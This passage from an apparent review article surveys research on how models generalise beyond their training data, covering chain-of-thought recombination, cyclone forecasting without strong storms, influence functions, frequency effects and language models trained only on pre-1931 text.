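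The new tasks also had the same form as the training tasks and came from the same bell-shaped distribution, so they were new only in a narrow sense. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested models on tasks less like their training data. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on about a billion sequences from several families of functions. When training mixed two families, such as weighted sums of all 20 inputs and weighted sums of only two, the model identified from the examples which family applied and predicted almost as well as a model trained on that family alone. But a model trained only on two-input sums did badly on 20-input sums, although both are linear.

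Another model learned from a mixture of straight lines and waves, and could continue either. The researchers then gave it examples from a line and a wave added together. Its predictions were reasonable when one of the two dominated, but when both contributed substantially, they were erratic and did not fit even the examples in the context. The model also made reasonable predictions for waves with moderately rare frequencies, but failed at extremely high or low ones. The training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 waves in a billion had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

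These findings are compatible. Raventós and colleagues found that thousands of examples from one family were enough for the model to handle the whole family. The model that Yadlowsky and colleagues trained on a billion examples from two families did not learn to add them, an operation that never occurred in training.

### Recombining familiar steps

Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. A model that has learned each step separately might be able to solve new problems by combining the steps in new ways.

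In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this with an artificial language of letter strings and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end of the string. Applied in that order, they turn ABCD into NOPQ and then OPQN. The researchers trained language models with between 62,000 and three billion weights on such problems from scratch, so the models could not have learned the answers from any other data.

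In one test, the researchers trained the model on three of the four possible pairs of operations: two alphabet shifts, and an alphabet shift combined with moving the first letter to the end, in either order. They withheld the fourth pair, which moves the first letter to the end twice. The model got every step and answer right on the pairs from training. On the withheld pair, it wrote the correct intermediate steps every time but gave the correct answer in only 0.01% of cases.

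Exact scoring makes this look somewhat worse than it was. Measured by edit distance, where 0 is a perfect match, outputs scored 0.13 on withheld pairs of known operations and 0.30 when training had included only the alphabet shift, so that the other operation was new.

A correct answer could also be misleading. When training covered the two operations in only one order and the test asked for the other, the model always gave the right answer but wrote the wrong intermediate string, because it performed the operations in the order it knew. Moving the first letter of ABCD to the end and then shifting the alphabet gives BCDA and then OPQN, the same final string as shifting first.

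Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to match the length they were trained on. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps failed on problems with more or fewer. Inserting, deleting or replacing a token in the question lowered accuracy, and insertions lowered it most.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" produced by patterns in the training data. They support this with a theorem similar to Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which allows more error as the distance between the training and test distributions grows. When the two have no overlap, as with a withheld pair of operations, the bound is at least twice the largest loss that can occur on one problem. The theorem is therefore consistent with any result on the withheld pair, and the evidence that the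 models failed comes only from the experiments.

The results have a plausible explanation that is less sweeping than the title. The training strings could vary widely, since there are 456,976 four-letter strings, but training covered at most three pairs of operations. A model can fit three pairs without learning to treat each operation as a separate, reusable step. A model also quickly learned to handle the withheld kind of problem when the researchers trained it further on data of which only about 0.015% showed such problems.

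Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) obtained much better results with a similar design in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They further trained Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model with about four billion weights, on sequences of six symbols. They used five operations, such as reversing a sequence or removing repeated symbols. At each step, the model wrote down the current sequence and the remaining operations.

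The researchers prepared training sets that differed in chain length but each contained about 5,000 steps, then tested each trained model on chains of up to nine steps. The five-step training chains used no more than two different operations each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

| Training chains | 3-step test | 5-step test | 7-step test | 9-step test |
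|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three steps | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three and five steps | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three steps, without written reasoning | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

A model can solve long chains that it wasn't trained on if it writes out its steps and was trained on some shorter chains. Liang and colleagues give a theoretical reason. Every failed chain has a first wrong step, and all the intermediate results before that step are correct. So if the model makes an error on at most 1% of correct intermediate results at each step, it fails on at most 9% of nine-step chains. The full theorem uses a different measure of error and an extra factor, but the sum of the risks at each step still limits the total risk.

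This argument requires the steps in a long chain to resemble the steps in training, and the results for one-step training suggest that accuracy can fall much faster with chain length when they don't. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, 91.8% accuracy on three-step chains would mean about 97% accuracy per step and about 77% on nine-step chains, but the actual accuracy on nine-step chains was 22.3%. One likely reason is that inputs in single-step training never list several remaining operations, so even the first step of a long chain has an unfamiliar form.

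Liang and colleagues also withheld particular operations from all multi-step training chains but kept them in single-step examples. Accuracy on nine-step tests ranged from 66.7% when they withheld duplication to 87.1% when they withheld reversal. To reach these scores, the model had to combine an operation it had practised only in single steps with others in a chain.

Accuracy also depended on what the model wrote down at each step. When the researchers left the remaining operations and the current sequence out of the record, average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step chains, but by little more than one percentage point on three-step chains. The model needs a full record of its progress on long tasks, though a shorter one may be enough for short tasks.

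Several differences could explain why recombination failed in one study and succeeded in the other. The later study used Qwen3-4B, which had already learned from a vast amount of text that may well include examples of reversing lists and removing duplicates. It also used more operations, trained the model on each one alone and recorded the state of the problem at every step. Broad pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues found similar weaknesses after training two pretrained models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their own artificial data. Liang and colleagues measured the effect of the written record separately, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much each remaining feature contributed. Language models can therefore recombine known steps in some cases, but knowing the steps doesn't guarantee that they will.

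### From abstract puzzles to everyday reasoning

In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether practising a form of reasoning on puzzles that contain no facts about the world also helps a model with problems about people, places and events. For deduction, the model had to work out which variables must be true for a logical formula to hold. For induction, it had to find the next number in a sequence such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110. The answer is 106, because every other step doubles the number and the remaining steps alternately subtract 4 and add 3. For abduction, which is reasoning back to a possible explanation, the model was given a goal and had to work out which starting facts could make it true.

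Two larger models wrote worked solutions to about 16,500 puzzles. The researchers trained two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on these solutions, using either one form of reasoning at a time or all three together. They then tested the smaller models on five sets of problems in ordinary language, including detective stories and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia.

The paper reports gains of up to 14.60 percentage points. The largest gain was on WinoWhy, one of five tests, where the Llama model rose from 48.6% to 63.2%. WinoWhy tests whether a model can judge if an explanation is sound, so guessing would score about 50%. Some other versions of the model scored only 20% to 26%, which suggests that part of the variation comes from whether a model gives a usable answer. Averaged over all five tests, the best gain was 3.8 points for the Llama model (from 55.4% to 59.2%) and 2.6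 points for the Qwen model (from 68.4% to 71.0%).

Those are the best of 64 combinations of model, teacher, type of puzzle and training method. In 34 of the 64, training on puzzles lowered the average score on the ordinary-language tests. The Llama model did worse on the detective stories in 31 of its 32 versions.

The Qwen model's results depended heavily on the training method. The most successful method, upcycling, copies parts of the network and trains only the added parts. It raised the model's average score in seven of eight cases, while the other three methods together did so in only two of 24.

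Cao and colleagues conclude that deduction transfers best. Their highest averages for the Qwen model support this, but the Llama model's highest average came from abduction puzzles. Deduction puzzles with solutions by the Qwen teacher lowered the Llama model's average under all four training methods. The study shows that training on abstract puzzles can improve reasoning in another domain, though usually by a few points and only with a suitable combination of data and method. The study controlled only this later training, and both smaller models had learned from ordinary language before they were trained on the puzzles. The everyday problems were therefore outside the domain of the puzzle training but not outside everything the models had learned.

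### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasting offers a test on real data. An AI weather model learns from past records to predict the next state of the atmosphere. These records cover only a few decades, so they may not include the worst storms that are physically possible.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. They trained some versions on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For others, they removed every sample in which sea-level air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly the storms of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale.

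The cut removed a quarter of the data, which could have harmed the model by itself, so the researchers trained a third group of models with a random quarter of the samples removed and all the strong cyclones kept. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. In this dataset, a Category 5 storm is one with a central pressure below 970 hectopascals for at least 12 hours.

The models trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well but tended to underestimate their strength. Removing a random quarter of the training data made little difference. The models trained without strong cyclones typically stopped intensifying a storm at around 980 hectopascals, close to the limit of their tropical training data. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than that limit, they predicted that it would weaken.

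In September 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from models trained with strong cyclones had the storm reaching Category 5, but about a day later than it did. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones had it weakening at first and then slowly recovering to a moderate Category 3, with no sign in the forecast that this was wrong.

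Ordinary tests would have missed the problem, because the models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the paths of the strongest ones. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are common in the training data.

The researchers then trained models without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These models did much better on Category 5 storms in that basin. They predicted that every test storm would intensify, and forecast pressures well below 970 hectopascals for many of them. For three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the forecasts were about as good as those of the models trained on all the data. Training on strong storms in one ocean therefore improved forecasts in another, even though the input implicitly contains information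 about location.

It matters that the storms work in the same way. All the models had trained on cyclones outside the tropics whose pressures were as low as those of the missing tropical storms. This had not helped, probably because those cyclones get their energy from a different source and have a different relation between wind and pressure.

*3DTCR*, a model that adds detail to coarse cyclone forecasts, is a weaker example of transfer. Its developers trained it only on storms in the western North Pacific. *3DTCR* (2026) reports that it also produced stronger winds and plausible inner structure for Tropical Storm John in the eastern Pacific and Hurricane Milton in the North Atlantic. Neither storm had detailed reference data, so the model's accuracy there is unknown.

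Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to fail on unseen extremes too, because they learn in a similar way, but they tested only FourCastNet. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer AI models with a leading physics-based system on 178 cyclones. Google DeepMind's FGN predicted storm location better than the physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that met the conditions for comparison. FGN and another of the newer models, GenCast, still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. Chalumeau and colleagues did not remove strong storms from the training data, so their results neither confirm nor refute the earlier finding about unseen extremes. They do show that AI models can get better at predicting where a storm will go without improving as much at predicting how strong it will be.

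A few examples of the missing kind of event may fill the gap. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports later work by Sun's team and others in which as few as five extreme storms, simulated with physics-based models, substantially improved an AI model's forecasts of such storms. This remedy works only if someone knows which kind of event is missing and has another way to generate it.

### Predicting without learning the law

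A model can predict new cases well without having learned the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The predicted forces did not follow this law. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched the predictions, they found different wrong formulas for different samples of planetary systems.

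Good predictions of orbits were therefore poor evidence that the model could handle a related task. FourCastNet had a similar weakness. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, a cyclone's winds and pressures should roughly balance, but in FourCastNet's forecasts they did not balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. This was just as true of the versions that were trained on strong cyclones and forecast them fairly well. Earlier training can also hinder later learning. In a 2026 cosmology study, pretraining on standard physics made it harder for a model to learn new physics.

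### Extremes, recombination and transfer

All these tests are called "out of distribution", but they are difficult for different reasons. An extreme event lies beyond the range of the training examples. Suppose a model has only seen storms with pressures down to 988 hectopascals. Many functions fit those storms equally well but disagree about what happens at 950, and nothing in the data shows which one is correct. More examples of mild storms don't help much, because they narrow down the function only where it is already accurate.

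In recombination, every part of the problem lies within the training range, but the arrangement is new. The model has to keep the operations separate and pass each result to the next, but it doesn't have to extrapolate how an operation behaves outside that range. Small errors can accumulate along the chain, which is why its length and a written record matter so much. The way of joining the parts also has to be familiar. Qwen3-4B had been trained to pass one result to the next operation, whereas the model trained on lines and waves had never been trained to add two functions.

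In transfer between regions, the process stays the same but its surroundings change. A model succeeds if it relies on features that matter in both places, such as the structure of a tropical storm, rather than features specific to one. Transfer from logic puzzles to ordinary language is a harder case of the same kind, because the surroundings change almost completely and it is less clear what the two kinds of problem share.

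An event that is extreme by local records can be a case of transfer for a model trained on data from the whole world. Rain over Dubai in 2024 was unprecedented there, but heavier rain had fallen elsewhere. According to Smart Cities Dive, Sun's team concluded that AI weather models could draw on events in other regions to forecast it. When an agent meets an unusual legal dispute or software fault, its users can't tell whether the case is an extreme or one of transfer unless they know whether the training data included a similar one from another country or program.

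### What small models can show about large ones

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and some of their numerical results don't carry over to larger ones. For example, a frontier model, one of the most capable currently available, is unlikely to start solving new tasks after training on exactly 16,384 old ones. It also isn't clear what counts as one task in natural language. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat their experiment with numbers turned into tokens, as in a language model, but training made little progress. They left open whether their results apply to language.

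The small size of these models is a weak reason to dismiss their failures. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 62,000 to three billion weights, and in the regression experiments a larger transformer needed more diverse tasks before it could solve new ones. But these comparisons varied model size while keeping the training narrow, whereas a frontier model is both larger and trained on a great many tasks and combinations of tasks. The good results with Qwen3-4B are consistent with broader training helping, although that study did not test breadth separately.

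The training method also differs. Most of these experiments trained models to imitate correct examples, while frontier models also go through extensive reinforcement learning, which can strengthen strategies that no example demonstrated. Liang and colleagues' theory explicitly excludes this kind of training, along with methods that search through many possible solutions while the model is running.

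Raventós and colleagues found a clear success in a small model, which is enough to disprove the claim that a transformer can never solve a task absent from its training. A failure in a small model can't establish that every larger model will fail, but it can show that a certain kind of failure is possible and that a particular test would not have revealed it. The cyclone experiment is valuable because it showed that good average scores can hide a complete failure on the most dangerous events, a problem that doesn't depend on FourCastNet being small.

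Repeating the cyclone experiment on a frontier model would be far more expensive. Sun and colleagues trained 25 versions of FourCastNet, each taking about a week on four specialised processors. They chose this model partly because newer weather models cost much more to train. A frontier language model needs vastly more computation to train even once, and to remove one ability from its data, researchers would have to find every document it might learn that ability from. They can instead take a finished model and control only its later training, but then they don't know what was missing from its original training data.

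## Studies that trace model behaviour back to its training data

Researchers who can't retrain a large model can still search its training data for the source of an ability. They can count how often relevant material occurs and check whether the model does better where the counts are higher. They can also estimate how much each document contributed to a particular answer.

### How often the material occurs

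Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers appear in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of English text. They compared these counts with the arithmetic performance of GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-weight language model trained on the Pile. The model had to multiply common numbers below 100 by each number from 1 to 50, after two worked examples in the prompt.

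The model's average accuracy was 35.9%. Accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of first numbers in the Pile than for the least common tenth, so it must have been at least 77.6% for the most common and at most 22.4% for the least common. The model did more than 20 points better with 24 than with 23. Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times. The gap was smaller on easier tasks. On addition problems, where the model averaged 88.2%, it was 16.8 points.

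Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, so *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer is a probable string of words, even on tasks with only one right answer, such as forming an acronym. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reported that models that link images with text needed exponentially more examples of a concept for each equal gain in accuracy on it. If ten times as many pictures of a bird species add five points of accuracy, the next five points require ten times as many again.

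### Whether reasoning models still show the effect

These early models mostly answered immediately. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the *Embers* tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning. One task was to decode messages in which every letter was shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. o1 decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable English answers, but only 47% of those with the least probable.

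The effect of task frequency had shrunk much further. Forming acronyms from the second letter of each word is rarer online than using the first letter, and earlier models did far worse at it. o1 scored 99.9% on the rare version and 100% on the common one. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version, so a gap in accuracy might return if a user capped its reasoning. A gap also appeared when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order.

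There is less evidence for later reasoning models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method in which a model works out a general strategy from a few examples, and this strategy is then added to the prompt. On the letter-shifting task, the method helped most with uncommon shifts, perhaps because the strategies included how to wrap round from the end of the alphabet to the beginning. It also helped weaker reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini at low reasoning effort. Models therefore seem to do worse on rare tasks partly because they fail to use an ability they already have. o3-mini is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is still unknown.

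### Why correlation with frequency does not prove copying

A model that had memorised multiplication tables would do better on numbers that are common in its training data, but so might one that had learned a method and was trained on more examples with those numbers. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Counting how often each number appears in the training data isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

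*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compared models' output with the statistics of their training data. Models translated better when the data contained more matching phrases, but their translations didn't follow the training distribution more closely. Larger models also produced more phrases that were absent from the data. On trivia questions, the output did follow the training statistics. Performance can therefore correlate with how often phrases appear in the training data whether a model is recalling that data or generalising from it.

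How often a name occurs in training data can also mislead a model without any copying. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports this effect in OLMo-2 1B, a small model with public training data. Early in training, when the model was asked which of two things was larger or older, its answers depended more on how often each name occurred than on the facts. This shortcut appeared within the first 200 training steps for comparisons such as the areas of US states.

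*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tested the effect of frequency itself by mixing artificial tasks into ordinary pretraining text at chosen rates. In one task, each of 100 tokens had a hidden value from 0 to 99, and the model had to output one of two labels depending on which of two tokens had the lower value. Larger models learned rarer tasks, so whether a task is too rare to learn depends on the model as well as the data.

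Rare material can even be useful. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied "monofacts", facts that occur exactly once in training. Suppose a training set has 10,000 statements, counting repeats, and 2,000 of them occur once. The monofact rate $\hat\mu$ is 0.2, which is also a standard estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will be new. Earlier work had used this rate to set a minimum on how often a well-calibrated model produces falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries come from the same unseen territory. Leaving out a term for sampling error, they prove that

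$$\text{expected probability of a discovery} \le \beta(\hat\mu + c),$$

where $c$ measures the model's miscalibration and $\beta$ is the highest chance that any plausible unseen candidate is true. If every such candidate has a 20% chance of being true and $c$ is 0.05, the limit is $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$. The model would also produce four plausible falsehoods for every discovery.

They then trained models on data with different monofact rates. The models had to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, or changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cut-off. More monofacts led to more discoveries. This held in two model families and at every reasoning budget tested, and differences in the variety of the data didn't explain it. The relationship weakened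 when repeated training made the models less well calibrated. The experiment tested only whether models could recover known results in two narrow fields, but it is evidence against judging training data only by how often each fact recurs.

### How researchers estimate influence

The direct way to test whether a document affected a model is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for each of billions of documents would take billions of training runs. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) did it for a single 194-token passage. Two training runs were bit-for-bit identical up to step 199, after which only one received the passage. The passage affected the model at first, but the effect had decayed by the end of training, so the measured influence depended heavily on when the researchers checked.

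Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The first step is to calculate, for every weight in the model, how a tiny change would affect the probability of the answer. The second is to do the same for a training document. If both lists favour moving the weights in the same direction, training on the document made the answer more probable. The third step corrects for how firmly the rest of the training data hold each weight in place. In symbols, the influence of document $d$ on answer $a$ is

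$$I(d,a)=\nabla L(a)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(d).$$

The loss $L$ is low when the model gives a text a high probability. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $H$ describes the curvature of the average loss over the training data.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the slopes are 2 and 1 for the answer, 1 and 1 for document A, and 2 and 0 for document B. Multiplying the answer's slopes by the matching slopes for each document and adding the products gives 3 for A and 4 for B. But suppose the training loss curves more sharply with the first weight, with a curvature of 4, than with the second, with a curvature of 0.5. Dividing each product by its curvature before adding gives A a score of $2/4 + 1/0.5 = 2.5$ and B a score of $4/4 = 1$, so A was the more influential document.

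For a model with seven billion weights, $H$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which first applied the method to language models of at least 810 million weights, replaced $H$ with a much more compact approximation. Later work has mostly kept its simplifications, often treating the layers as independent and leaving out the attention weights, which a model uses to relate different parts of a text to each other. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that, for a tiny model, leaving the attention weights out of the calculation lowered a score for the accuracy of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely does.

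### Procedures and answers

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to investigate whether models solve problems by recalling answers. They studied two Command R models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on 80 answers per model. Half of the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half asked for simple mathematics with the steps written out, such as calculating $(7-4)\times 7$ or finding the slope of a line between two points.

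For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, even when they counted documents that each contained one step. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, answers to individual steps were in the five million documents but ranked outside the top 500.

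The influential documents for mathematics questions tended to show a method. Documents that calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that was influential for one slope question was usually influential for others with different numbers. This wasn't true of most factual questions, or of control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning.

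These findings are compatible with the frequency results, because a model can learn a method from many documents and still carry it out less reliably on unfamiliar numbers. Ruis and colleagues also chose kinds of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, whereas GPT-J-6B failed at most of its multiplications and had no room to write out steps. Their study therefore gives little information about the problems that models get wrong.

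The five million documents were a sample of about 2.5 billion tokens, which could have missed rare documents that are decisive for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the documents they found were so relevant and because simple subtraction is a common subject. They also left out the later training that turned the base models into assistants. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) offers support from an experiment that changes the training data. Training models first on abstract material generated by simple algorithms improved their later results in language, code and informal mathematics, although the largest model had only 1.3 billion weights.

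### Tests on open training data

Outsiders can check such claims on fully open models, whose developers publish the training data as well as the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open reasoning model with 32 billion weights that performed nearly as well as the best models of its size whose training data is not public. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for passages that match a model's output word for word.

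A training passage that matches a model's output is not necessarily the source of the model's ability. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which used the tool on moral judgements, cautions that matches from later training may reflect similar phrasing rather than the source of the moral knowledge. Exact matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming a program's variables broke the matches and made the tool ineffective on passages longer than 15 tokens.

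In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions against training data whose effect on the models they had verified. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that showed a chosen grammatical pattern or connected two names in a fact. They kept the test questions that only the models trained with those sentences got right, and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences near the top.

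Results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100%. Many of the other sentences were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both names. With the models trained on Wikipedia, most of the top sentences mentioned only one, such as Paris without France.

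Influence rankings can therefore miss documents that state an answer, so the absence of answers in Ruis and colleagues' rankings is weaker evidence than it first appears. Their contrast between facts and mathematics is more reliable because they used the same method for both. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one type of method can give an incomplete view, and that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they prefer.

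A model can often still state a fact after the obvious evidence for it is deleted from the training data. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, such deletion lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited documents in which two names occurred together, then repeated part of a model's pretraining. They found that such documents help a model learn the connection but don't fully explain what it learns. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed Persian sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and the model still got many facts right in Persian. A stricter removal, based on the subject alone, lowered accuracy much more, while removing a similar amount of unrelated text hardly changed it. A researcher who deleted only the obvious sentences might therefore conclude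 that the model had reasoned its way to an answer when it had used clues in the remaining text.

### What closed data leave unsettled

For most frontier models, outsiders can't carry out any of these checks. Ruis and colleagues could study Command R because several of them worked at Cohere. OpenAI hasn't published the details of o1's training, so McCoy and colleagues had to use how often tasks appear on the internet as a proxy for how often they appeared in that training. If o1 decodes a rare cipher, it may have a general method, or OpenAI may have included many such ciphers in the model's post-training.

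Publishing the training documents would not be enough to explain all of a model's behaviour, because in reinforcement learning a model also learns from its own attempts. *Olmo 3* reports that continuing this stage on the same set of problems raised the model's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, by 20 points, a gain that counting documents could not have predicted.

### Models with a historical cut-off

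Researchers can avoid part of this problem by training a model only on text from before a certain date, so that later inventions are new to it. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) call these "vintage" language models. They trained theirs, talkie, which has 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained TypewriterLM, which has about seven billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models with a cut-off of 1918 and lists other vintage models, including Ranke-4B, a family with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946.

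Levine and colleagues tested whether such models could learn to program in Python, which was created decades after the cut-off. They put a few example programs in the prompt and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the modern web, but improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, talkie received a program that encodes a message by shifting letters five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

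Levine and colleagues read this as a sign that talkie had understood the idea of an inverse. But the change is only one character, and a model with 100 attempts may find one by trial and error. The result still shows in-context learning with material that was almost certainly absent from training, which is harder to establish for a modern model, even with rarely used programming languages. The model was far from writing useful software.

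All of this depends on keeping later text out of the training data. Dates in library catalogues can be wrong, and old books may have modern introductions or footnotes. Luo and colleagues found that the catalogue sometimes gave only the year a journal began, so later volumes were included by mistake. They traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this error. Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude, to judge talkie's answers, and an early version of talkie began to write in the list format of web articles. Luo and colleagues instead restricted the answers in their training examples to words from the historical source passages, plus a few common function words. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) requires the texts used in both stages of training to predate the cut-off.

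One check for leakage measures the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events from different years. Both talkie and TypewriterLM assigned lower probabilities to later events, but a modern model did not. Luo and colleagues also asked models to explain events and give their dates. talkie did this correctly for 34.5% of events before its cut-off and for none after it. TypewriterLM's best version did so for 6.2% of events before its cut-off and 0.1% after it.

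A low score on later events is weak evidence against leaks when a model recalls so few earlier ones. Talkie's result was clean, yet Levine and colleagues report that the model has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. As Willison (2026) noted at its launch, talkie's weights were public but its training data were not, so outsiders couldn't search the data for other leaks.

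### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of this kind: train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915 (quoted in Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

Current historical models are too weak for their failure to be informative. On the harder part of a set of school science questions, most with four choices, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 51.6%. Both also learned almost entirely from English text, but Einstein and many other leading physicists of the time published in German. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model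 about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would still be far behind current models.

A success would be hard to interpret for the opposite reason. Many later books discuss general relativity, and a few stray pages in the training data could supply the central idea. The people running the test also know the answer, so they could hint at it through their questions or pick the one promising derivation out of thousands.

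*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that more data and computation would probably not be enough, because some discoveries require considering new kinds of explanation as well as generalising from observations and deducing consequences. Its main example is Max Planck's 1900 proposal that energy comes in discrete amounts, which had no place in classical physics. On the opposing view, discovery is a search for the shortest description that fits the evidence, so a strong enough learner could reach Planck's assumption from the measurements that classical physics failed to explain. Researchers could test this disagreement with a capable model trained only on data from before the discovery. Planck's discovery would be an easier place to start than Einstein's because it involved much less new mathematics.

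## Tests of finished models on unfamiliar tasks

Outsiders can't see a closed model's training data, but they can take problems the model can solve and pose them in a form it has rarely encountered. If the model solves the familiar version but fails the unfamiliar one, it has the method the problem requires, so the change of form must have caused the failure. This inference holds only if the new form is no harder than the familiar one, which is often difficult to achieve.

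Early tests of this kind made small changes. Sharma and Chopra (2026) mention two in *EsoLang-Bench*. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic problems, than on GSM8k, a similar set that had circulated online for years. Reordering the answers to multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy on another popular test by up to 13%. Other researchers changed a rule but kept the procedure, for example by setting addition problems in base nine. In that base, 5 + 6 is 12 (one nine and two units), but a model that only recalls ordinary sums will answer 11.

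Reasoning models have narrowed some of these gaps. On McCoy and colleagues' two acronym tasks, OpenAI's o1 did almost as well on the rare version as on the common one. Sharma and Chopra tested newer models on a much larger change, and those models lost nearly all their accuracy.

### The same problems in rare programming languages

EsoLang-Bench has 80 programming problems, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty. Easy problems include adding two whole numbers and repeating a line of text. Medium problems include shifting the letters of a message along the alphabet, and hard ones include checking whether brackets balance. Problems at the top level include finding the longest increasing sequence in a list of numbers.

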